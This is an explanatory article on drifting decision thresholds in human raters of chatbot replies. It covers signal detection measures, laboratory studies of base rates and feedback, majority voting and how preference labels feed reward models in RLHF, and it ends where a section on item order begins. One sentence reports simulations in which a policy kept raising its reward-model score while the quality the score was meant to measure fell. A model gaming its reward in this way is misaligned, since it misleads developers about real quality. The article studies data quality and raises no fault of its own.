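# Drifting decision thresholds in human raters and their effect on preference data

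## What a decision threshold is and how ratings become training data

A decision threshold is how strong the evidence must seem to a person before they answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A radiologist has one for deciding that a shadow is a tumour, and a juror has one for deciding that a defendant is guilty. People who rate the output of AI systems have them too. A chatbot's reply must seem harmful enough before a rater marks it harmful, or good enough before the rater approves it. Developers collect many of these judgments, called preference data, and use them to train and test their models. If a rater's threshold moves during the work, which is called threshold drift, two replies of the same quality can get different labels.

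Suppose a rater marks chatbot replies as harmful or not, and she catches 77% of the harmful ones in her first hour but only 60% in her fourth. She may have become worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, or she may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before she marks a reply as harmful. The drop in her catch rate isn't enough to show which happened, and the two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at seeing faults.

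### What the rater sees and where she draws the line

Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. Its modern form dates from the early 1950s, when statisticians and psychologists of perception converged on the same analysis (Wixted, *Signal Detection Theory*, 2026).

The theory treats the rater's impression of a reply as a single number that represents how harmful the reply seems. This impression is noisy. A harmless reply about medication may look alarming, and a harmful one may look routine if she skims it. So the impressions from harmless replies form one bell curve, and those from harmful replies form another with a higher average that overlaps the first. The rater sets a threshold on this scale and marks every reply above it as harmful. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will misclassify some replies.

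A harmful reply above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless reply above the threshold is a false alarm. Write H for the share of harmful replies that she marks harmful and F for the share of harmless replies that she marks harmful. These two proportions are enough to recover both quantities of interest:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The rater's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The quantity c, which psychophysicists call the criterion, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the rater is strict, or reluctant to say "harmful", and a negative c means she is liberal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026)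 applies the same formulas to language models that must decide whether to act. Readers who compare studies should check the sign of c, since Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus from its formula, and Wixted's article uses both conventions.

Suppose the rater starts with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold. The table shows two different afternoons in which her catch rate falls by the same amount. The last two columns assume 1,000 replies, of which 200 are truly harmful.

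| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Replies marked harmful | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 336 | 77% |
| Threshold rises by 0.5 | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 204 | 84% |
| Sensitivity falls, threshold stays neutral | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 441 | 60% |

The two afternoons differ in their false alarms. A stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this argument about vigilance research, the study of people who watch for rare events over long periods. It also notes that people raise almost no false alarms in the classic vigilance tasks. A rate near zero has little room to fall, so a stricter threshold then looks just like a loss of sensitivity. An annotation project whose raters hardly ever flag a harmless reply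 would have the same problem.

The column of correct labels shows why accuracy is a poor guide. When the rater's threshold rises, she misses 35 more harmful replies, but her accuracy goes up because she also stops flagging 97 harmless ones, and most replies are harmless. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Wixted says explicitly that the theory doesn't determine where the threshold should be. The person sets it, under the influence of instructions and incentives.

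Separating d′ cleanly from c depends on assumptions, chiefly that both curves are normal and equally wide. If harmful replies vary more than harmless ones, which seems likely when "harmful" covers everything from rudeness to bomb recipes, a pure change of threshold also changes the measured d′. If the harmful curve were 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, with the same distance between the averages, moving the threshold by the same 0.5 would raise the measured d′ from 1.25 to 1.42, even though the rater perceives the replies exactly as before. Graded ratings can reveal this problem where yes-or-no labels can't, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, because they yield several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates.

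The formulas also give no usable number when a rater flags none of the harmless replies in a short block, or all of the harmful ones, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by treating zero out of n as half an item out of n, but an estimate from a handful of items is still weak. This is a problem for anyone tracking a threshold from hour to hour, because they have to divide the data into blocks.

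### Bias, drift, reaction and noise

The textbook theory also assumes that each rater keeps one fixed threshold for the whole session. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard calculation of d′ and c needs this assumption, and that there is now much evidence against it. Ignoring shifts in the threshold distorts both estimates. If the rater with a d′ of 1.5 spends half her day with her threshold 0.75 below the neutral point and half with it 0.75 above, her pooled record shows 72% hits and 28% false alarms. The formulas then give a c of 0 and a d′ of about 1.15, so an analyst would report an unbiased rater of middling sensitivity, although she was biased all day and her d′ never fell below 1.5.

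It helps to take the threshold apart. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, model it, item by item, as a sum:

threshold = fixed baseline + slow drift + reaction to the previous item

The baseline is personal bias. Some people consistently flag more items than others, and that constant difference is not drift. Drift is the slow component. The threshold changes little from one item to the next, but over hundreds of items it can wander far or move steadily in one direction. Reactions to recent items or answers are short-lived. One type is serial dependence, which *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* describes as a pull of the current judgment toward earlier items or answers. Another is a habit of repeating or alternating one's last answer. *Choice history biases subsequent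 evidence accumulation* reports that people show this habit even when experimenters randomize the order of items, and that its strength varies considerably from person to person. Noise is the momentary variation in impression and threshold that does not carry over from one item to the next.

A drifting threshold is easy to confuse with the influence of past choices. Gupta and Brody simulated a decision-maker whose threshold drifted slowly and who ignored past trials. On each trial the threshold kept 99.95% of its previous deviation from the baseline and took a small random step. Over 5,000 trials this produced long stretches of lopsided choices, and a standard analysis made the simulated agent look as if it tended to repeat itself, more strongly after errors than after correct answers. The tendency looked stronger after errors because errors cluster when the threshold is furthest from the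 baseline, and the next choice is then likely to lean the same way. So a log in which "harmful" tends to follow "harmful" does not prove that one verdict influences the next. Distinguishing drift from influence takes a model that tracks the threshold over time.

The rate of positive labels can also change because the replies change. If the developer switches to a safer chatbot at noon, raters will mark a smaller share of replies as harmful in the afternoon even if their thresholds stay the same. The definition of drift therefore refers to items of the same quality, and a falling rate of positive labels is at most a reason to investigate further.

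The effect of threshold drift on training depends on whether raters drift together. If one rater grows stricter after lunch and another more lenient, their shifts add noise, which averaging over many raters reduces. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that common working conditions could push many people's judgments in the same direction, which averaging would not correct. They distinguish a rater's changing state from the stable traits, such as beliefs and background, that most research on annotators has studied. If a fifth of the labels came from raters in a state that made them 15 percentage points likelier to prefer a certain kind of reply, the pooled preference would shift by 3 points, and collecting more labels in the same way would not reduce that shift.

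Correlation among raters is a separate problem because it makes the data look more informative than they are. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Agreement checks don't protect against this, because raters who drift together still agree. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no data, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label chatbot replies. Still, the distinction it draws is sound and applies to any cause of drift, such as stress, a revised rubric or a surge of unusual prompts that reaches every rater in the same week.

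### What raters record

The yes-or-no label is one of several forms of preference data surveyed in Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training chatbots with human feedback. Some applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Others ask for a score from 1 to 5. The most common method is to show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, sometimes allowing ties and often asking how much better. Raters need a different set of cut-offs for each form.

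| Form | What the rater records | Cut-offs involved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | A verdict on one reply | One |
| Graded rating | A score from 1 to 5 for one reply | Four, one between each pair of neighbouring scores |
| Forced choice | A or B | None for quality, though a rater may favour one position |
| Choice with ties | A, B or "tie" | Two: how much better A must seem, and how much better B must seem |
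| Choice with strength | Eight steps from "A much better" to "B much better" | Seven, of which the middle one divides A from B |

On a graded scale, a rater's cut-offs can shift independently. For example, she may become reluctant to give a 5 but keep the same cut-off between 2 and 3.

Wixted notes that a person making a forced choice between two items has no threshold to set, because she takes whichever gives the stronger impression. Stanislaw and Todorov specify that this holds only if she doesn't favour either alternative in advance. A rater with a slot bias, such as a leaning toward the reply on the left, does have a threshold. It applies to the difference between the replies, and it can drift.

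If the form allows ties, the rater must decide how large a difference has to be to count. If it forbids them, she has to pick a winner even when two replies seem equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters then choose at random, and shows that a model trained on these forced answers misestimates how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Comparisons that record the strength of a preference carry more information, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which they did better than bare choices. Developers often discard this detail. Lambert reports that some of the early work at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, collected eight-step comparisons and then reduced them to a plain A or B for training. After such a reduction, a change in what a rater counts as "much better" no longer affects the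 training data, but a shift in her cut-off between A and B still does.

Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons. One method pairs the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. In any comparison, "chosen" means only that the reply was judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for using these records. People can't judge each of the millions of replies that a chatbot produces in training, so the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the score r.

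Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In it, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, an option has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. The model is closely related to signal detection theory. Louis Thurstone had already proposed in 1927 that the share of people who choose one option over another measures the psychological distance between the two. His model used the normal curve rather than Bradley and Terry's logistic curve.

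For each recorded comparison, the reward model scores both replies, the formula turns the difference into a probability for the reply that the rater chose, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise that probability. The adjustment is small if the probability was already 95% and large if it was 10%. If raters pick A over B three times in four, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this procedure as logistic regression on score differences and concludes that the score has no absolute meaning, because adding 10 points to every reply to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward model trained this way learns which reply is better, but it has no built-in point at which a reply becomes good enough.

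Recent projects use this method. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training reasoning models, took a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that outputs a single score, and trained the model for one pass through its human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry objective. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which released one of the few large public collections of human comparisons, trained its conventional reward models with a scaled version of the same objective.

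In this basic form, the Bradley-Terry equation has no term for who made the choice or when. It treats each label as a noisy measurement of one stable preference. If raters become stricter about blunt replies halfway through a project, the reward model cannot attribute the change to the raters, so it fits a compromise between the earlier and later standards. Analysts who examine the data afterwards may not be able to identify the cause either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that released datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but almost never record what each rater had seen before or how long they had been working.

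In the last stage the developer trains the chatbot itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that it doesn't run off into strange text that happens to score well. In the ideal case the outcome has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

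Here λ is the strength of the penalty. This step can magnify small errors. If a reply scores 0.12 too high, its odds against a rival reply rise by about 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates the ideal, but it is well known that it can overshoot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to simulations by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising after the quality it was meant to measure had begun to fall.

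### Judgments without a right answer

Calculating d′ and c requires knowing which replies are truly harmful. The correct judgment is known when a reply contains a wrong sum or broken code, but not for much of what raters judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long.

RLHF presupposes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation then recovers the truth from disagreement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept this as a fair approximation when one reply is plainly better. But they argue that on value-laden or unfamiliar questions, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, or answer without having one. Such a rater may contradict herself a week later even if her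 threshold hasn't moved, because there was little to apply it to.

Raters also differ over what they are measuring. "Helpful" may mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. One rater's interpretation can also change over time. If she gradually comes to weigh warmth above accuracy, she will rate some replies higher and others lower, so she hasn't simply become stricter or more lenient. Signal detection theory uses a single scale and doesn't naturally represent such a change, but an analyst who applies its formulas anyway will still get a value for c.

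Without an outside truth, drift can be measured against the rater's own earlier labels for the same items. Noise changes her labels in both directions about equally often, whereas a raised threshold for harm changes many more from "harmful" to "acceptable" than the reverse. Drift can also be measured against a rubric that the project has agreed on, with examples that experts have already labeled.

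A rater who starts out too lenient and moves toward the project's rubric has drifted from her earlier standard, but her later labels may well be better. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched developers grade language model outputs and found that grading changed the developers' criteria. They worked out what they wanted by seeing what the model got wrong. The researchers named this criteria drift and compared it to teachers revising a marking scheme after the first stack of essays. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats it as a standing problem for software that asks users to write down their criteria before they have read any outputs. The teachers in the comparison, though, go back and regrade the early essays. Unless the rater also revises her early labels, the dataset contains both of her standards, and the reward model trains on the mixture.

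## Laboratory experiments on base rates and feedback

Changing the base rate, the share of items that belong to the positive category, reliably moves a person's threshold. In the laboratory, psychologists can change the base rate while keeping the items the same, which lets them distinguish a moving threshold from a change in the material. Some experiments found that people become stricter when positive items are rare, while others found that they become looser. Much of the difference depends on whether participants receive feedback on whether their answers were right.

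### Rare weapons

In a visual search task, people look for a target among other objects, such as a letter T among many Ls. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people miss a larger share of the targets when few displays contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate. Two years later, Wolfe and a larger group had volunteers search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. According to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), their misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. The main cause was a stricter threshold, which made the volunteers less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon.

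Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a base rate of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. People's thresholds were on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter at the lower rate, a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Thresholds moved more when the gap between the two base rates was wider.

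The true effect may be smaller, because small studies in the collection tended to report the most extreme shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also had usable data. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues calculate that even an unusually weak future result should show a slightly stricter threshold at the low base rate.

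Becoming stricter is not necessarily a mistake. If a share p of the replies is harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest wrong labels is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

If a rater has a d′ of 1.5 and one reply in ten is harmful, she will label 77% of the replies correctly with a neutral threshold. By the formula, the threshold that maximizes her accuracy is about 1.46. She would then label 91% correctly but miss 76% of the harmful replies. Giving her a goal other than overall accuracy might help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal across targets than when they were equal.

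Some misses in a search task have causes other than the threshold for calling something a target. Searchers also decide when to stop looking, and they give up sooner when targets are rare. Some misses may be hasty key presses after a long run of empty displays. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) defended a view like this in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* and showed that such misses are easy to reduce. Haste can't fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare, because Colquhoun and Baddeley had already found the same effect in the 1960s in tasks that present one item at a time and require no search.

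### Blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift in the opposite direction. In the first study, people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, ranging in colour from very purple to very blue. They pressed one key for "blue" and another for "not blue", and got no feedback on their answers. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot on.

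The group with a constant share of blue dots judged the colours the same way at the end as at the beginning. As blue dots became rare for the other group, their concept of blue expanded, and they called many in-between dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. Levari and colleagues, who ran seven studies in all, named this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

| Study | People analysed | Judgment | What the researchers varied | Result as positives became rare |
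|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is the dot blue? | Blue share fell from 50% to 6% | Looser |
| 2 | 39 | Is the dot blue? | A warning that blue dots would become less common | Looser |
| 3 | 91 | Is the dot blue? | An instruction to be consistent, with or without a prize | Looser in every group |
| 4 | 37 | Is the dot blue? | A sudden drop instead of a gradual one | Looser, by about the same amount |
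| 5 | 22 | Is the dot blue? | Blue share rose from 6% to 50% | Reversed: stricter as blue became common |
| 6 | 48 | Is the face a threat? | Share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Looser |
| 7 | 84 | Should this research go ahead? | Share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Looser: more rejections |

In the third study, the researchers asked some participants to give the same answer if they saw a dot again. They gave others the same instruction and offered them $10 if they were among the five most consistent people in the study. In the statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was 22 without any instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the prize. The prize seems to have reduced the shift somewhat, but the instruction alone did not.

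The seventh study most closely resembles rating text. Participants played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using scores that a separate group of 361 people had given to a larger pool. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that was described as a remedy for itching but would cause it. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

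Levari and colleagues compared people's early and late answers to items at the same point on the scale. They did not calculate d′ or c, because they held that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. The samples were small and every participant was a Harvard student, but Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reproduced the colour result in two experiments with carefully selected colours.

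### The same dots with and without feedback

The visual search experiments and the dot experiments differ in many ways, and Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback was the important difference. They ran the dot task online with 60 people and analysed the data of 51. Everyone judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer on whether it was correct, and another 600 without feedback. In both halves the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 dots and then dropped to 10% without notice.

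With feedback, people became stricter after the drop and called fewer dots blue at every point of the colour range. Without feedback, the same people became looser. Their d′ hardly changed in either case.

Feedback also made people's boundaries more similar. To say whether an answer was correct, the researchers had to decide where blue begins, and they chose the middle of the range. People who got no feedback used their own idea of blue, and their boundaries varied widely. This matters for labelling projects, which use feedback to make raters agree, because in this experiment feedback also meant that people's boundaries moved in the same direction when blue became rare.

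A second experiment replaced the colours with shapes that ranged from very rounded ("Bouba") to very bumpy ("Kiki"). The 48 participants saw definitions and examples before they began. With feedback, they again became stricter when Boubas became rare. Without feedback, they became looser, but only if they did that half of the experiment first. Those who did the half with feedback first kept the strict threshold they had learned there. Sensitivity fell a little in some conditions, for example from 2.59 to 2.33, so the threshold accounts for most of the change but perhaps not all of it. In further experiments, Lyu and colleagues switched to red and green, used textures instead of plain colours and had people respond only to targets. Unlike feedback, none of these changes reversed the direction of the shift.

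The dot experiment also showed some carry-over. People who started with feedback were stricter about calling dots blue when the feedback stopped, even though half the dots were blue again, and they kept missing some of the most obviously blue ones. Hasty key presses don't explain this well, because people who began without feedback should have made the same slips when blue became rare, and they didn't.

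Carry-over can also be useful. In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts with common targets and feedback among longer periods with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets.

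### Why the threshold moves

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave the same way throughout and use whatever information they have to check that they are doing so. Without feedback, they can only monitor their own answers. With feedback, they can monitor their errors. A rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold would see the following in 100 replies:

| | Replies flagged | Misses | False alarms |
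|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 are harmful | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 of 100 are harmful | 28 | 2 | 20 |

If a rater has only her own answers to go by, she notices that she is flagging far fewer replies than before. She may conclude that she has become too reluctant to flag them, and loosen her threshold. If someone marks her errors, she sees that nine in ten of them are false alarms and tightens her threshold. She may not make either change deliberately.

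This explanation accounts well for the reversal but less well for Levari's second study. Participants who had been warned that blue dots would become less common knew why they would be pressing "blue" less often, but they still loosened their thresholds. Lyu and colleagues reply that people often make poor use of base rates even when they know them. People do sometimes use them, though. Trueblood and colleagues (2021) told participants the exact share of cancerous cells before each block of images and gave no feedback during the main task, and participants became stricter when the share was low. That task differed from the dot task in several ways, including having correct answers and practice with feedback, so we can't tell from this comparison why knowing the base rate worked in one and not the other.

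Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, offers a different explanation for the looser shift. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among the items they have seen. With equal weight on the two parts, the judgment is

J = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of items below it)

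Suppose replies are spread evenly in harmfulness from 0 to 100, so half lie above 50, and a rater flags those with a J above 0.5. A reply at 45 has a position of 0.45, and 45% of the replies lie below it, so its J is 0.45 and she lets it pass. Now suppose that only 6% of the replies lie above 50, with the replies on each side of 50 still evenly spread. The reply at 45 has the same position, but about 85% of the replies now lie below it, so its J rises to 0.65 and she flags it. The boundary between passing and flagging has moved from 50 to about 35, although she applies the same rule.

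Unlike the idea that people monitor their own answers, range-frequency theory predicts that a borderline reply should seem milder if the few remaining harmful replies include much worse ones, because it then sits lower in the range. In the example, stretching the top of the scale from 100 to 200 moves the boundary back from 35 to 42. Levari tested this prediction in 2022, and Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that widening the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift toward a looser threshold. People in such an experiment still give the rare answer less often, so they should have loosened their threshold anyway if they were only compensating for that. The result is the best evidence for range-frequency theory, at least for tasks without feedback. But the theory in this form has no term for feedback, so it can't by itself explain why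 people became stricter when Lyu and colleagues provided it.

The shift could also be the sum of many small reactions to recent items and answers, with no separate response to the base rate. These reactions occur even when the base rate is constant, so researchers can measure them then, predict the shift they would produce in a stream with few positives, and compare that with the actual shift. These predictions have matched the size of the shifts in the colour, face and ethics tasks.

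Mühlbauer compared range-frequency theory with criterion-setting theory, a 1984 model built partly to explain how one judgment depends on the last. Both predicted the size of the colour shift and how it developed over time, so a good fit to the usual experiment can't distinguish them, and they may describe the same process at different levels of detail. Measuring judgments after the base rate recovers would be more informative. If the shift comes from reactions to the last few items, it should fade within a few items, whereas a lasting change in the concept would persist. Albrecht and Spektor regard which of these happens as an open question. The answer would be useful to labelling projects because a better mix of items would quickly correct a short-lived shift.

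Albrecht and Spektor also point out that models designed to minimize errors usually favour the more common category, which is the opposite of concept change. They trained a small neural network that processes sequences on correctly labelled numbers, and numbers from the high half became rare midway through. On a new stream with few high numbers, the network labelled almost all of the low ones correctly but only 61% of the high ones. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence isn't enough to produce the human effect. However, training on correct labels is a form of feedback, so the network may be more comparable to the people who became stricter in Lyu's experiment than to Levari's participants.

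### Blood cells, letters and bodies

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested whether feedback matters as much with more realistic material. They showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 people who examine blood samples professionally, and asked them whether each image showed a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, returned to the task of searching for a T among Ls and gave feedback to one group but not another.

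| Experiment | People | Base rates | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Lyu and colleagues | 51 | 50%, then 10% | Stricter | Looser |
| Shapes, Lyu and colleagues | 48 | 50%, then 10% | Stricter | Looser, but unchanged right after feedback |
| Blood cells, novices, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | 25 | 50%, then 20% | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Blood cells, professionals, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | 21 | 50%, then 20% | Stricter | No reliable change |
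| Letter search, Cox | 106 with feedback, 98 without | 80% and 20% | More misses | More false alarms, misses unchanged |

All five experiments found the expected result with feedback, but the results without it are less consistent. Novices who judged the blood cells without feedback first went from a c of 0.04 to −0.09, a slight loosening that could easily be chance. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result from a task in which people watched for road hazards. Without feedback, people's thresholds became neither stricter nor clearly looser. In Caruso and colleagues' own pooled data on visual search, feedback after each answer made the shift toward a stricter threshold larger, but the shift did not reverse without it.

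With feedback, the professionals' thresholds moved less than the novices' did, but they still moved, even among people who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year. The professionals who began without feedback were already strict, with a c of 0.37 when half the cells were abnormal. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that these professionals brought the threshold from workplaces where abnormal cells are rare, though the researchers don't know how rare. Novices who had just finished the part with feedback carried a strict threshold into the next part, where half the cells were again abnormal. Their average c there was 0.89, and they showed no sign of adjusting over its 120 images.

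Social context may matter too. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments by Devine and colleagues in which people's idea of "overweight" expanded as heavier bodies became rare, but only when they judged women's bodies, not men's. If the shift depended only on the mix of items, it should have appeared for both. The result for women's bodies is itself uncertain. The original test had 419 women as participants. Clearer Thinking, a project that repeats published psychology experiments, reran it in 2024 with 201 and did not find the effect. It attributes the failure mainly to the design, which it had copied from the original. The women who were supposed to see the mix of bodies change saw very few in-between bodies, where a change of threshold would show. A study of drift in ratings of chatbot replies could have the same flaw if all the replies were clearly fine or clearly harmful.

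### Why a majority vote may not help

Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the majority's answer. If a change in the base rate moves all the raters' thresholds in the same direction, majority voting can increase the resulting error.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, demonstrated this with blood-cell data that Trueblood and colleagues had collected. In one of the two experiments that produced the data, 57 students judged images in blocks, and some of them worked mainly on blocks in which only 10% of the cells were abnormal. The students knew this figure and got no feedback after the practice blocks. On average they missed 51.1% of the abnormal cells. Epping and colleagues then simulated votes by randomly drawing up to seven judgments of the same image and taking the majority's answer.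 At the 10% base rate, the majority missed more abnormal cells as the number of judgments increased. At base rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, voting reduced both misses and false alarms. Epping and colleagues went on to test remedies in a field experiment.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each of three raters has the same chance p of recognizing an abnormal cell, and they judge independently. The majority is right if all three recognize the cell, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

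P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.489, the students' average, the majority's chance is 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, so misses rise from 51.1% to 51.6%. With seven raters they would rise to about 52.4%. One rater's chance minus the majority's is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive whenever p is below one half. A single rater then does better than a vote, and the vote's disadvantage grows as more people vote.

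The rise of half a percentage point is an average that hides larger changes for individual items. If each rater has an 80% chance of recognizing an obvious case, a majority of seven raters will recognize it 97% of the time. If the chance for a borderline case is 30%, a majority will recognize it only 13% of the time. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct. The harmful items that disappear from the data are therefore the borderline ones, from which a model could learn where the boundary lies.

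In signal detection theory, the average miss rate passes 50% when the raters' threshold, c, is greater than d′/2, the average impression that a harmful item makes. For raters with a d′ of 1.5, that happens when c passes 0.75. At a 10% base rate, they would make the fewest errors with a c of 1.46, almost twice as high. At that threshold, one rater catches 24% of the harmful items and a majority of three catches 14%.

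The failure comes from the majority rule, not from using several raters. A project could instead flag an item if any of three raters flags it. If the raters' judgments were independent, this rule would catch 87% of the abnormal cells at the students' hit rate, but it would also raise a false-alarm rate of 5% per rater to 14% for the group.

### From dots to chatbot replies

These experiments establish that the mix of items can move a person's threshold while sensitivity stays nearly the same, and that instructions and experience don't reliably prevent this shift. They are much weaker evidence of how far the threshold of someone who rates chatbot replies would move. Dots vary in one respect and take about a second to judge, whereas a reply can be polite, accurate and dangerous at once and takes much longer to read. The only written materials in Levari's studies were proposals of at most 37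 words. With long replies, as in visual search, raters may also miss harmful content without any change in threshold. A rater who has found nothing harmful in the last 50 replies may stop reading the next one halfway and miss a dangerous passage near the end.

The clarity of the standard probably matters as well. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that a letter is plainly a T or an L, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what is blue or unethical. They place blood cells somewhere in between. The shift toward a looser threshold seems most dependable where the standard is vague, although they say no study has tested this systematically. Harm labelling ranges from clear cases, such as working instructions for a bomb, to unclear ones, such as a tactless remark to someone in distress. One would therefore expect raters to loosen their thresholds more for tactless remarks, and less in projects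 with a detailed rubric.

Laboratory experiments usually give feedback immediately after each answer. In real projects, raters may get feedback only on gold items, which have known answers and are mixed into the work, or in a weekly summary. Lyu and colleagues said in 2021 that the effects of delayed or partial feedback were unknown. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given after a whole block of trials, but all six of their estimates came from one publication. All these experiments change the base rate within a single session, whereas in a real project it may change over months as a chatbot becomes safer.

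With those reservations, the experiments support two predictions about what happens as developers improve their models and harmful replies become rarer. Raters who get prompt feedback on their answers, or who know how rare harmful replies have become, should apply the label "harmful" less readily and miss more of the harmful replies that remain. Raters who get no feedback and have only a vague definition should apply the label more readily and start to flag replies they would once have let pass. The evidence for the first prediction is firmer, since several experiments without feedback found no change.

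The difference could be large enough to mislead a developer about whether a model has improved. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from an old model and 50 of 1,000 from its successor are harmful, and the raters have a d′ of 1.5. With a neutral threshold, they flag 336 of the old model's replies and 254 of the new model's. If their threshold rises by 0.5 before they rate the new model, they flag only 130 of its replies, which exaggerates the improvement. If it falls by 0.5, they flag 426, and the new model appears more harmful than the old one.

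## Experiments on item order and anchors

The order of replies can affect their labels even when the share of harmful ones stays constant. A moderately rude reply may look harmless straight after a death threat. Psychologists call this effect contrast, in which an item seems weaker after a strong one and stronger after a weak one. Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which a rater's new answer resembles her last one. She may press "harmful" more readily if she has just pressed it. After a harmful reply, contrast raises the rater's threshold for harm and assimilation lowers it.

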